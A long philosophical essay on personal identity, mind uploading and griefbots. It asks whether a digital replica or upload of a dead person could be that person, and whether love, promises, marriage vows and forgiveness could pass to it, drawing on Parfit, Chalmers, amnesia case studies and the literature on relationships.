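Other philosophers believe that survival depends on a further fact beyond the body, the brain and mental life, such as the presence of a soul. An upload could then match Marta in every detail and still not be her. If her soul went with the copy, the upload would be her, but no examination of it would show whether this had happened.

Parfit argued that it is implausible that a question about one's survival must always have an answer, though he admitted he could not disprove it. Karpus and Strasser illustrate the problem with this belief by imagining teletransporters that make mistakes. One mistake changes a traveller's favourite ice cream, while another turns Angela Merkel into Donald Trump. If there is always a fact about whether the traveller survived, then somewhere between these extremes a trivial difference, perhaps in one brain cell, must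 separate survival from death. Parfit thought it more likely that the question has no answer in the middle cases, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066.

According to Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, subject to certain constraints. If the scanner destroys the traveller, the duplicate is the closest continuer and therefore is the traveller, but if the traveller's body lives on, the duplicate is someone else. This fits many people's reactions to both versions of the story, but as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), it makes a person's survival depend on what happens to something else. The theory might also appeal to Marta's widower, since the replica may be the nearest thing to her that is left. But the replica may not be close enough to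 count as her. Without some minimum standard of closeness, the theory would imply that a dead novelist with no replica survives as her collected letters.

### Uploading Dave

Chalmers asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. To answer the first question, he imagines tiny devices that replace a brain's neurons one at a time, each with exactly the same inputs and outputs as the neuron it replaces. The person behaves as before and keeps saying that they are conscious. Chalmers finds it most plausible that consciousness stays, because the alternatives are hard to believe. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron would make all the difference. If it faded gradually, someone whose vision had shrunk to black and white would sincerely report that nothing had changed. The argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

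Even if an upload has the same kind of consciousness as the original, it may not be the same person. A molecule-for-molecule twin would have experiences just like yours, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead.

Chalmers then sets out an argument against survival. A machine scans a man named Dave without harming him and runs the upload. There are now two beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions.

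1. When the brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave then, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

His argument for survival starts with a slower procedure. Surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month, for 100 months. If $D_n$ is the person after $n$ months, it seems that no single month's operation replaces him with somebody else, so

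$$D_0 = D_1 = D_2 = \dots = D_{100}.$$

Dave has then survived as a fully digital system. The surgeons could do the same work over hours, minutes or seconds, and there seems to be no threshold speed above which Dave would die. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

These arguments can't both be sound, and each has a weak point. Someone who accepts the closest-continuer view can reject the second premise of the argument against survival. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the harmless scan as fission, with Dave surviving as both BioDave and DigiDave. A critic of the argument for survival can reply that many small changes add up to a large one, or that the partly replaced brains carry Dave's identity from one stage to the next, so an upload that skips them produces only a copy. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate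 before a destructive upload and is reasonably confident of survival only in a gradual one.

Gradual uploading has to start while the person is alive, with a working brain, so mourners cannot begin it. An upload of Marta that begins after her death depends on the least certain step in Chalmers' argument, the step from gradual replacement to copying all at once.

Massimo Pigliucci is more pessimistic in *Mind uploading* (2014), a reply to Chalmers. John Danaher sets out Pigliucci's objections in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. A computer model of rain isn't wet, and a model of photosynthesis makes no food, so a model of a brain may have no experiences. Neurons also have to grow, form synapses and respond to chemical signals, and perhaps only certain materials can do this. Chalmers accepts the point about rain but answers that a simulated computer really is a computer.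 His case depends on consciousness being more like computing than like wetness, and his thought experiment about replacing neurons is meant to show that it is. Nobody has replaced a brain in this way, so Pigliucci can reasonably say that whether artificial neurons would work is an empirical question.

Pigliucci argues that destructive uploading is suicide or murder because it amounts to harmlessly copying a person and then killing the original. Danaher objects that Chalmers had already made this argument and that Pigliucci does not address gradual uploading.

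Professional philosophers are divided. The survey described by Bourget and Chalmers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, though not all of them answered every question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures for those who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |
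| Teletransporter, with new matter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |

The psychological view of identity was still the most popular, with 44%, against 19% for the biological view and 15% for a further fact. Some respondents may have doubted that a digital emulation would be conscious, since only 39% in the same survey accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. In an earlier PhilPapers survey, from 2009, verdicts on copying varied with theories of identity. According to Chalmers, supporters of the psychological view favoured survival over death in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

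### Rebuilding a person from records

Chalmers also considers reconstructing people whose brains were not preserved. A highly advanced AI might use surviving evidence about Einstein, such as medical data, genetic material, recordings, his writings and other people's testimony, to build a system that works as his brain did. An optimist could compare this to Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that it creates at best a copy of him. Chalmers expects people to judge this case much as they judge other uploads.

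Einstein's reconstruction would use the same kinds of material as Marta's replica, but that doesn't make a griefbot an early, crude upload. A griefbot's makers aim only for suitable sentences, which a system can produce without working like anyone's brain. An AI that tried to reconstruct the brain itself would be short of evidence, because many different brains could have sent the same ten years of messages, including brains with different memories of the wedding. Chalmers suggests that knowledge of how human brains work in general would narrow the possibilities, and that detailed brain images would narrow them much further. Where the records ran out, the AI would have to fill in what was likely. For example, the resulting person might sincerely seem to remember a blue umbrella at the wedding because most umbrellas in such families were blue.

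Parfit later held that psychological continuity counts whatever its cause. This supports the reconstruction's claim wherever the records preserve something of Marta's mind, but not in the case of the umbrella, which does not come from any memory of Marta's.

### What a replica might preserve without being the person

*Survival as a Digital Ghost* (Steinhart, 2007) presents a less demanding idea of survival. Steinhart's digital ghost consists of a diary and an animator. The diary resembles a huge spreadsheet, with a row for each moment and a column for each source, such as photographs, phone calls or heart rate. The animator is a program meant to reconstruct the person's point of view from the diary. A visitor chooses a date, and the ghost answers as the person would have answered then. A ghost of the person at seventy should have forgotten much of her childhood, even if the diary describes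 it in detail.

Steinhart calls this an "animated auto-biography" and says people can survive in it, but he says the same of photographs and diaries. He is less interested in whether the ghost is the same person than in whether it gives that person a presence in the world. Such a presence requires good records and a convincing performance. His test is whether a friend or relative, typing questions, takes the ghost for the person. A system without any conscious experience could pass. He imagined ghosts for 2016, 2026 and 2056, and described only the 2056 ghost as conscious. It has a detailed model of its owner's brain for every day of the owner's life.

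He expected that in 2026 a wearable device would record nearly everything its owner said and did. In practice, the animator has developed faster than the diary. The word "autobiography" also suggests that the subject wrote the book, but Marta wrote messages to particular people, and her husband and a company turned them into a life story in her voice.

Karpus and Strasser start from Parfit's idea that psychological connectedness comes in degrees. They argue that if a replica's outputs depend causally on a person's beliefs, tastes and character, a "sliver" of that person's personhood might extend to it, though far too little to make it the same person. They contrast a "fully-fledged" replica, which would carry over the whole of someone's psychology, with a "zombie" replica, which uses information about it but experiences nothing. Their example of a possible zombie replica is a chatbot built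 to represent someone.

Karpus and Strasser leave open whether psychological connection requires consciousness, and so whether the replica could carry even a sliver of Marta. If it does, the chatbot can still pass something on between people, as a book can. If Marta's niece talks to the replica and sincerely adopts Marta's view that weddings should be small, a sliver of Marta extends to the niece, with the replica only as the medium. Unlike a book, a chatbot also generates new wording for the person, so it interprets her as well as transmitting her.

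Karpus and Strasser ask whether this conclusion is "bonkers", since it implies that parts of Jesus and Muhammad continue to exist in their followers. They think one could reject the premises for that reason, or accept the conclusion and insist that a sliver is not a person. If we accept it, "extend" means too little to support a claim to memories. A reader who has absorbed Parfit's philosophy can't say "I remember writing *Reasons and Persons*". Karpus and Strasser also describe Patrick Stokes's view that the dead might persist in such replicas as *persons* but not as *selves*, and that only a self can recall past experiences.

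Iglesias and colleagues ask what people want from a longer life, leaving aside whether a replica continues a person. They discuss three aims: to go on having experiences, to leave a legacy, and to support the people and relationships one cares about. A replica can meet the first aim only if it is conscious and its experiences count as a continuation of one's own. They assume that current and near-future language models have no subjective experience, so a replica that runs on one can't meet this aim.

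Iglesias and colleagues illustrate legacy with a novelist who has Alzheimer's disease and has written four-fifths of her last book. She trains a model on her writing, prepares a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run the model after her death. If it produces an ending she would have endorsed, Iglesias and colleagues think it fair to say that she finished the novel through it. Her wish to finish the book can come true without anyone experiencing anything, whereas a wish to see Halley's Comet in old age fails if the person is in a coma when the comet returns.

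The novelist's example works because so much of the ending came from her. She chose the model's training, wrote the outline and gave the instruction. If Marta left half a novel and no plan, a chatbot's ending would owe much less to her. The software does not need to say "I" as the author in either case, since a human editor could complete a dead friend's book from her notes and sign the preface with his own name.

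The aim of supporting loved ones is less clear. A system without experience can pass on advice that Marta prepared, or help her husband remember her. Iglesias and colleagues suggest that it might even sustain parts of the relationship, as a person may keep relating to a partner in a coma. That depends on whether a relationship requires experience on both sides. In a reply, *I Contain Multitudes* argues that no single type of replica is likely to serve all these aims. It distinguishes, for example, a replica kept as a family heirloom from a surrogate that carries on someone's projects. Christos Lazaridis states a stricter view in the title of his reply, *Digital Doppelgängers: They Will Matter When Conscious* (2025).

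Iglesias and colleagues also ask whether people have self-interested reasons to care about replicas that experience nothing. They tentatively rank such replicas below conscious duplicates, and conscious duplicates below a future self with the same brain. All three relations come in degrees, so the novelist might reasonably spend her last lucid months on the model rather than on a rushed ending. This may be a good reason to want a replica, but it doesn't turn the replica's statements about her childhood into memories.

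### Events after the copy

Even on the most favourable theory, there is a gap between when a person is copied and when the copy wakes. Eric Schwitzgebel explores this gap in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) by imagining Shriya, a conscious AI person with humanlike emotions who backs herself up every year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a technician restores her from a backup made in March. The restored Shriya feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her partner tells her the main events of the missing months, and she has to retake her knitting course.

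Schwitzgebel supposes that the restored Shriya keeps her possessions, but he is less sure whether she is responsible for what the earlier Shriya did after the backup. In July the earlier Shriya promised to give lectures in China, which the restored Shriya dreads doing. Perhaps she should keep the promise if the backup is five months old, but she may not have to if it is five years old. If the earlier Shriya committed a crime in July, the restored one could point out that a second body might have been running since March. That second Shriya would clearly not be guilty of what the first did in July, and the restored Shriya's case differs only in that her body started later.

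Parfit's account supports part of her defence. The Shriya of July and the restored Shriya are both psychologically continuous with the Shriya of March, but not with each other, because chains of continuity run in only one direction in time. However, the defence may be too convenient, since a person could plan to commit a crime and then escape punishment by restoring herself from an earlier backup.

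The age of the backup also affects how much Shriya has lost. Losing five months might be more like amnesia than death, while being restored from a backup made at age five would be much more like death. In *Strange Intelligence*, a draft on the moral puzzles of unhumanlike AI, Schwitzgebel describes a dilemma in which people can either keep a sharp line between life and death, so that death loses much of its moral significance, or keep that significance and let death come in degrees.

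Suppose a clinic scans Marta's brain in March and she dies in August. In July she forgives her brother after a long quarrel and tells her husband. Even if an upload made from the scan is Marta, continuing from March, it wakes up still angry with her brother. Her husband can tell it what happened, and it may decide to forgive her brother too. If it then says "I remember forgiving him in July", it is claiming a memory that only the Marta who lived on after the scan had.

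## Arguments over whether love, friendship and duty pass to a copy

In the Branch-Line Case, the duplicate on Mars loves the dying traveller's wife, and Parfit lists this among the facts that would console the traveller a little. The wife might see it differently, since she has to decide whether the man on Mars is her husband, a stranger with her husband's feelings, or someone she could come to love. Marta's widower faces a similar decision when the replica says "you are my husband", and his decision depends partly on what his love for Marta attaches to.

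### Loving someone for their qualities

According to one old view, people love each other's qualities. Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, traces it to the speech in Plato's *Symposium* that Socrates credits to the priestess Diotima. Diotima argues that people love only what is good. A lover who starts with one beautiful body should learn to see the same beauty in other bodies, then in souls and sciences, and finally love the good itself. Pascal wrote more bluntly that "we never love anyone, but only qualities". He thought that if a man stops loving a woman when smallpox ruins her looks, he never loved *her*. He said the same of people who love someone for his judgement or memory, because that person could lose either and still exist.

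This view leads to what philosophers call the problem of fungibility. Something is fungible if a similar thing can replace it without loss, as two five-dollar bills can replace a ten. The argument that people are fungible too runs as follows:

1. What justifies my love for someone is her qualities.
2. An exact copy has the same qualities.
3. Whatever justifies loving one person equally justifies loving anyone else who has it.
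4. So I have as much reason to love the copy, and would lose nothing by an exchange.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love points out a worse problem. If someone funnier and kinder came along, I would seem to have a reason to "trade up".

One reply is that the argument confuses the grounds of love with its object. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, compares love to the word "water". People may first have picked out water by how it looked, but the word came to refer to the substance itself. Marta's jokes may likewise have drawn her husband to her, but he came to love Marta herself. This explains how he can love a person rather than her qualities, but not why it would be unreasonable for him to accept an equivalent. Some philosophers accept the argument's conclusion. Neera Badhwar thinks that people are replaceable in principle, though hardly ever in practice, and that we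 experience those we love as irreplaceable. Iacona also argues that those we love are replaceable in a sense.

A griefbot fails the second step, so this dispute doesn't apply to it. A novelist can write kind dialogue without being kind, and a griefbot can likewise reproduce Marta's phrasing without having her qualities. Only something like an upload could have those qualities.

### A history that the copy did not share

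Robert Nozick held that love is historical. It may begin with someone's characteristics, but it "is not transferable to someone else with the same characteristics". Robert Kraut explained this with an analogy to proper names, drawing on Saul Kripke's work. A person's only belief about the singer Chubby Checker may be that he wrote "The Twist", which is false. When they use his name, they still refer to Checker rather than the song's actual writer, because a chain of past uses connects the name to him. Kraut thought that a lover's attachment is similarly connected to one individual.

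Amélie Rorty objected that such "rigid" love ignores how much people change each other. Grau replies that loving a particular person doesn't mean loving her whatever she becomes, or wanting her to stay the same. Kraut himself wrote that "every love has its limits". If anything, someone who loves a set of qualities has more reason to fear change.

Grau tests whether friendship passes to a copy by imagining a swap. A close friend leaves for a planet exactly like Earth, where she will live the life she had planned just as successfully, and a perfect duplicate takes her place here. The duplicate is just as good company, but Grau expects most people to feel a loss. They might also feel insulted if their friends were happy to swap them for a duplicate. He makes a similar point about a wealthy family that funded a $2.3 million project to clone its dog, Missy. Critics called the family too sentimental,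 but Grau thinks it was not sentimental enough, because it seemed ready to give Missy's place to another dog with the same coat and temperament.

The shared-history argument can be put in three steps:

1. What makes someone irreplaceable to me is the history that she and I actually had.
2. A copy took no part in that history, even if it seems to remember it.
3. So the copy can't take her place.

Parfit argued that love can pass to a copy. He imagined a community in which everyone over thirty uses a machine once a year that destroys their body and produces a healthier copy. A newcomer falls in love with one of them, Mary Smith. Parfit claimed that the newcomer would and should love the Mary Smith who comes out of the machine. He agreed that an identical twin could not simply take her place, because love involves a shared history, but he thought the copy's complete quasi-memories of that history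 were enough.

Grau thinks this account makes the past matter only for its effects. A couple's history helps them get on now, but a duplicate of one partner, with the same apparent memories, would get on with the other equally well. He thinks lovers also care about what actually happened. Likewise, most people who want to see the *Mona Lisa* would not accept a perfect duplicate.

It is harder to explain why the past should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that having once loved someone does not obviously justify loving them still, particularly if they have lost the virtues that first justified it. Nozick later suggested that lovers form a "we" that becomes part of who each of them is, so leaving for a better partner would destroy part of oneself. Badhwar objected that someone who could never leave, no matter what their partner became, would be an addict rather than a lover.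 Niko Kolodny answers that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her". *On “Love as Valuing a Relationship”* (2007), a blog essay about his paper, argues that this explains the reasons for love better than it explains what love is.

Grau thinks that attachment to an individual, like concern for one's own survival, needs no deeper justification. Both are among the basic concerns that people use to justify other things. This is a fair defence of a widower who refuses a copy of his wife, but it gives him no argument against a widower who accepts one.

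The second step depends on the kind of copy. If gradual uploading preserved Marta, the upload did take part in her marriage, because it is Marta. The shared-history view therefore doesn't rule out every upload, and which ones it rules out depends on the theory of identity. Parfit and his critics should agree that love doesn't pass to a griefbot. His case for loving the new Mary Smith relies on her complete quasi-memories and her psychological continuity with the old one, and a system built from messages has neither.

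### A new love for the copy

Parfit may be right that people would love the copy, and even that they should, but that wouldn't mean the old love had passed to it. Milligan's *The Duplication of Love's Reasons* argues for this using Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. Kelvin, whose wife Rheya killed herself about ten years earlier, arrives at a station above a planet with a strange ocean. The ocean produces a duplicate of Rheya, who seems to have her memories and can't bear to be apart from him. Kelvin eventually says he loves the duplicate, though he knows she is not Rheya.

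Milligan thinks that some of Kelvin's reasons for loving his wife, Rheya, such as a gentle manner or a sense of humour, would also apply to her duplicate. Others apply only to Rheya, who was there when he needed her and came to love him through her own agency, whereas the duplicate loves him because the ocean made her that way. But Kelvin also has reasons to love the duplicate that he never had to love Rheya. The duplicate is vulnerable in a way that Rheya was not, she and Kelvin share an extreme situation, and she exists because of his desires and guilt, which makes him something like her parent.

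Kelvin and the duplicate may also come to love each other at different speeds. On Milligan's account, loving someone means that your own contentment comes to depend on how they are doing, and this takes time. The duplicate can love Kelvin at once because she starts with Rheya's feelings, but he can't simply redirect his feelings for Rheya to her. Milligan claims only that the familiar stories don't show that all the reasons for a love can be duplicated, not that duplicating them is impossible.

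An upload that was not Marta would be in much the same position as this duplicate. It might wake up feeling that it had been married for nine years to a man who had never met it. If he had commissioned it, he would owe it a good deal of care as the person responsible for its existence, not as its husband.

### Whether a chatbot can continue a relationship

Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025) argue in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* that a relationship with a griefbot cannot continue the relationship with the person who died. Their argument doesn't depend on how different the two relationships are, since most people would say that a couple who go from friends to spouses to bitter enemies have had one relationship throughout.

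Instead, they use stories about secret swaps. In the film *Swan Song*, a dying man, Cameron, arranges for a clone with all his memories to take his place, and his wife Poppy never finds out. Campbell and colleagues add that Cameron is later cured and lives on in isolation. In another case, a mother brings home one of her newborn twins, believing that the other has died. After a week, someone switches the babies and she bonds with the second without noticing. In both cases, they say, the woman's relationship with the first person has become one of separation, and she has unknowingly begun another. They conclude:

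1. If my relationship with a griefbot continues my relationship with a dead person, the griefbot is that person.
2. A griefbot is never that person.
3. So my relationship with a griefbot never continues the old one.

They support the second premise by noting that people often build such systems while the original is alive, when there are plainly two of them. The chatbot could hardly become the person at the moment of death, since nothing in the program need change. It also has no physical continuity with the person and, they argue, no psychological continuity, because the way a language model works gives little reason to think it has beliefs or desires. This last point is disputable, since describing how a system produces text does not settle whether it understands any of it. But the premise does not depend on it, because even if the chatbot had beliefs, they would not thereby be a continuation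 of Marta's.

The first premise is easier to dispute. In the swap stories the original is still alive somewhere, which makes it easy to see the newcomer as an intruder. Parfit's divided man, who is identical to neither survivor, is a better test. If one of the two transplants had failed, most people would say that his wife's relationship with him had continued. It would be odd to tell her that it ended because both succeeded. So perhaps a relationship can continue without strict identity if enough of the person's mind carries over. This objection might support an upload's claim to the person's relationships, but not the claim of a chatbot that carries over only a record of what the person wrote.

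A mourner might reply that a new relationship would be enough if it were as good as the old one. Campbell and colleagues list what makes close relationships valuable in themselves, including mutual understanding, affection, trust, shared enjoyment and a voluntary commitment to spend time together. They imagine May, who knows that her friend Jay behaves perfectly but experiences nothing. Jay can't end the friendship, and he describes days that never happened, much as a griefbot might say it spent the afternoon baking blueberry muffins. They think May would be better off with an ordinary friend. Someone who judges relationships only by what people can observe would disagree.

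Their claim covers only good human relationships. They accept that a chatbot may be better than a bad marriage, and that consciousness may matter less in friendships based on usefulness or fun. They also decline to predict whether griefbots will do more good than harm.

### Relational scarcity

Software can talk to any number of people at once, which no spouse can do. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2024 that digital duplicates could make people less scarce by letting them act in many places at the same time, though each person would remain unique. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, a 2024 reply by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, introduced the idea of relational scarcity, meaning the limits on the number and depth of meaningful relationships a person can maintain.

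Duplicates could let a person interact with more people. An influencer's duplicate can chat with thousands of followers, who may enjoy it and get useful advice. Voinea and colleagues don't think duplicates can directly deepen relationships, because both people have to live through a relationship for it to be valuable in itself. If I send a duplicate to see my friend Eve, I miss the conversation, and she spends it with an imitation. The duplicate might still help indirectly, by taking over routine exchanges and leaving me more time for Eve.

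Part of what Marta gave her husband was time she could have spent on something else, while the replica gives up nothing to talk to him. Scarcity matters because it makes people choose, and their choices show what they care about. It doesn't create the value itself, since Marta's evenings with him would not have been worth less if she had had thirty hours in a day. Several conscious uploads could each have a deep friendship with a different person, but none of them would have chosen its friend over the others' friends.

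### Three places a replica might have in a survivor's life

A replica could have the old relationship only if it were Marta, or close enough to her by Parfit's standard. An upload might meet this condition, unlike a replica built from records.

A copy might instead have a new relationship that begins with its first conversation. An upload with experiences of its own certainly could. For a chatbot, "relationship" may be too strong a word. The widower's attachment and the history of their conversations are real, and the chatbot can truthfully say that they have talked every evening since March. But if the chatbot has no experiences, the affection is all on his side, and the chatbot can't truthfully say that it has missed him.

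The replica can also have a role in his continuing bond with Marta. The term "continuing bond" comes from a model of grief in which a relationship can outlast a death. Campbell and colleagues list visiting a grave, keeping up shared traditions and telling stories as ways to sustain the bond, and they think talking to a griefbot could be another. Voinea and colleagues suggest that a duplicate might preserve a "residue" of the old relationship's value by rehearsing shared memories. Like a photograph album, a replica can play this role without being Marta or feeling anything.

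The third-person mode suits this role better, because "she loved tulips" leaves Marta as the other person in the bond. Commercial systems don't always stick to one mode. When Campbell and colleagues tried a griefbot from You, Only Virtual, it sometimes talked about watching Hitchcock films and at other times said it was a "virtual personality". Researchers would need interviews rather than thought experiments to find out how far mourners distinguish the three possibilities.

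### Promises to the original

Suppose Marta's husband promised her he would never sell the house. Years later he can't manage the stairs. He asks her replica what to do, and it says it releases him from his promise.

Normally only the person who received a promise can cancel it, and it isn't enough that she *would* have done so. A lender who would have written off a debt if asked has not written it off. The replica could therefore release him only with Marta's authority, although its words might still be useful as a message or a prediction.

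If Marta once wrote, "Sell it if the stairs get too much," she released him from the promise herself. The replica is only repeating her words, and he would do better to read the message. If she never wrote anything like that, the replica may still offer a reasonable guess about why she wanted the promise. Perhaps she wanted the children to have a home to come back to, and they have since moved abroad. He might then conclude that the promise no longer covers his situation, but that would be his own interpretation, and her sister's opinion could be better evidence for it than the replica's guess.

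Marta could also have given the replica authority in advance by telling her husband to ask it if he was ever in doubt and do what it said. If it released him, he would be free because of her instruction, just as he would be if she had left the decision to a friend or a coin toss. This would still be a poor arrangement, because the man who wants to be released would word the question and could ask it again. Since the software chooses its words partly at random, it might tell him to keep the promise one day and release him the next. Campbell and colleagues note that some services let users shape a chatbot by voting its replies up or down, so he could gradually train it to release him.

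If the upload were Marta, it could release him from the promise. If it were not, it might still seem to remember receiving the promise and might care about the house as much as she did. That would be a reason to consult it, but the promise was not made to it. If two uploads from the same scan disagreed, neither would have a better claim to speak for her.

If Marta had promised to teach her niece to drive, an upload of Marta might feel bound by that promise, and would probably want to give the lessons anyway. A chatbot could give the niece tips, but on Campbell and colleagues' account it can't commit itself to anything, so it can't take over Marta's promise.

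### Marriage vows and forgiveness

Traditional wedding vows last until death, so a widower doesn't need anyone to release him from them. But suppose he remarries a year after the funeral, and someone then starts an upload of his late wife, Marta. If the upload is Marta, then death arguably never parted them, and he has made vows to two living women. If it is someone else, his vows to Marta don't bind him to it, and the two of them would have to make new ones. A chatbot can produce the words of a vow on request, but they would bind nobody on its side.

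Ordinarily, only the person who suffered a wrong can forgive it. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan describes a general who had a small boy killed. Ivan says the boy's mother may forgive the general for her own suffering but has no right to forgive him for her son's. A griefbot has even less standing than the mother, because it has suffered nothing it could forgive. The same limit applies to the Arizona video in which Christopher Pelkey's likeness spoke of forgiveness. His relatives could forgive the harm done to them and say what they believed he would have felt, but they could not forgive his killer on his behalf.

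Suppose that Marta's husband had an affair she never discovered. He confesses it to the replica, which replies, "I forgive you." Nothing in her messages bears on the affair, so he learns at most how someone who wrote like Marta might have answered. He may not learn even that, since companies generally design these systems to be accommodating. An upload might be badly hurt by the news even if it was not Marta, and it could forgive him for that hurt. It could forgive or refuse to forgive what he did to Marta only if it was Marta.

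Marta could also have forgiven him while she was alive, by recording a message that forgave him for anything he had kept from her. A playback system could then let him hear it, and the forgiveness would be her own. He might still wonder whether she would have recorded it if she had known what he was hiding.

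## Patients whose own past feels second-hand

Doctors and psychologists have seen a few patients who described their own past accurately but felt that it had happened to somebody else. These cases were observed, whereas a philosopher who imagines a copied memory can decide how it feels to have it.

### Knowing about an event and recalling it

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished two kinds of memory. Semantic memory holds facts, such as that grapes are edible, usually without any trace of when or where the person learned them. Episodic memory holds events from a person's life, and recalling one normally feels like going back to it. Semantic memory can also hold facts about oneself. Klein and Nichols (2012) give the example of knowing where you were born, which nobody knows by recalling the birth (*Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*).

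Someone who says "I got married in the rain" may be recalling the wedding or may only know that it rained, and the wording doesn't reveal which. A person can know a fact that includes a place and date, such as that John Lennon was born in Liverpool on 9 October 1940, without recollecting how they learned it. Klein (2013), in *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations occurring at retrieval*, uses this example to explain why Tulving later distinguished episodic memory by the kind of awareness that comes with it. Episodic recall brings a sense of living through something again, which Tulving called autonoetic, or self-knowing, awareness.

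Brain damage can destroy a person's memory of events but spare much of their knowledge of facts about themselves. *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge* (Tulving, Schacter and colleagues, 1988) describes K.C., a 36-year-old man with a severe head injury. His intelligence was normal and he knew some scattered facts about his life, but he could not remember anything that had happened to him. Klein and Nichols discuss D.B., who suffered brain damage after a cardiac arrest. He knew what sort of person he was, but he could recall no event from his life and was "unaware that he had a past".

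After surgeons removed a large part of H.M.'s medial temporal lobes to control his seizures, he could not form new episodic memories and did not know whether his parents were alive. But he loved telling people about the guns he had owned as a boy in Connecticut, and he seems to have taken for granted that he was that boy.

These patients make it harder to infer what a replica can remember from what it can say. D.B. could describe his own character well, so a replica that describes its original's character well has done no more than he could. If it also gets the main facts of the life right, it has done somewhat more than K.C., who recalled none of the events behind the facts he knew.

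### R.B.'s unowned memories

R.B., the patient Bernecker discusses, was a 43-year-old engineer when a car hit him on his bicycle in 2002. The collision broke his ribs and pelvis, collapsed a lung and injured his head. He had trouble concentrating and some difficulty with language, and he lost his memory of several days before and after the accident. He scored slightly below healthy people of his age on tests of verbal fluency and short-term memory.

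Klein interviewed R.B. about his earlier years, asking him to recall events and to say whether he could do so at will and whether the memories felt like his own. R.B. had stopped taking painkillers by then. He could say where he had lived, who his friends were and what he used to enjoy, and other people confirmed the events they could check. But about two months after leaving hospital, he said he did not "own" any memory from before the accident. He could see himself as a child on a beach in New London with his family, but it was like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation". He could also picture himself studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, and he compared this to imagining something his parents had described from their own college days.

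Most of his sense of himself was intact. He knew his own character, and his memories of what had happened since the accident felt like his own. So did the fact that he had a degree from MIT, though his memories of being there did not. He could plan ahead with the help of lists. Having to learn to walk again didn't depress him, because he did not feel that he was the person who had once been able to walk.

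The feeling of ownership came back one memory at a time, in no order he could make out. He might own one memory but not a related one. After about eight months he seemed to own them all, including the memory of the lounge at MIT.

Klein and Nichols concluded that recalling one's past has at least two components, one that supplies the scene and another that supplies the sense that it is one's own. They suggest that a brain mechanism normally puts "I" into the scene, and that the injury disrupted this mechanism for R.B.'s older memories. They can't say why the injury spared the newer ones. If they are right, Schechtman was wrong to argue in 1990 that the "mineness" of a mental state cannot be separated from its content. Quasi-memory would also be less far-fetched than it sounds, since R.B. could recall the beach without feeling that he had been the child on it.

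### Disagreement about what R.B. had lost

According to *The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling*, people can typically tell from the feeling of remembering that an event is past, that it belongs to their own past, and that their present image of it comes from having experienced it. Klein and Nichols think that R.B. had lost the sense that the past was his own. Roache thinks the loss went further. R.B. said that the scene in the lounge had "the feeling of imagining", and she takes remarks like this to mean that his memories did not feel like memories at all. She adds that if memories never felt like memories, people could not tell them from imaginings without outside help, and would have no direct knowledge of their past. R.B.'s few months in this condition therefore don't show that memory in general could work without the sense of mineness.

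Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replied with more quotations from the interviews. R.B. compares his older memories to watching a film about himself that he didn't make, and says of the newer ones that he was there. Klein argues that a man who could tell the two apart knew what a memory felt like. He also argues that neurology has no other case in which a lifetime of imaginings turned into memories within months. This second argument doesn't answer Roache, who accepts that the older memories were memories all along and disputes only how they felt.

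One of the new quotations makes Klein's position harder to defend. In it, R.B. says his old memories feel "like facts I know", such as that Washington was the first president, whereas elsewhere he insists that he was remembering "scenes, not facts". Klein had already conceded in 2013 that R.B. might have been working out his past from semantic memory. He preferred an explanation he considered simpler, in which the brain keeps a single store of content and a memory becomes episodic only if recalling it comes with a sense of reliving it.

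The philosopher Jordi Fernández proposes that R.B. had lost the sense that his memories matched the past. In *The experience of ownership in memory*, a post about his 2019 book, Fernández notes that R.B. described the beach scene as "of me" and had a sense of being there in the lounge. Someone who could not identify with the person in the scene would be unlikely to talk like that. Fernández defends the same view in *The ownership of memories* (2023). In *The sense of mineness in personal memory*, Trakas (2021) objects that Fernández leaves out remarks that fit his theory badly, such as R.B.'s comment that it wasn't "me" who once could walk.

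Trakas also doubts that anyone should build a theory on this patient. Nobody has reported another with exactly his condition, which was temporary, and only one group of researchers interviewed him. They have published fragments of the interviews and little formal testing. In one version of the quotation about the lounge, R.B. says he can "re-live" the scene, but a later paper gives the quotation without those words. The case is fair evidence that someone can be right about his own past and feel no connection to it, but much weaker evidence about what had gone wrong in his brain.

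### A past learned from other people

R.B. still had his memories of the beach, however they felt to him. In 1988 Donald Stuss and Antonio Guzman described a patient, J.V., whose illness had destroyed his episodic memory of most of his life. He could still form new memories fairly well, and he relearned the facts of his past, including specific times and places, through conversations and photographs.

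Klein and Nichols report that the events J.V. relearned felt to him like stories and facts other people had told him, not like things that had happened in his life. He could recall being told about an event but not the event itself. Trakas adds that he often knew where a particular piece of information had come from. *Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use* describes a patient, CC, who developed a similar amnesia a few days after a general anaesthetic. CC did not remember his own wedding, but he too relearned some of his life.

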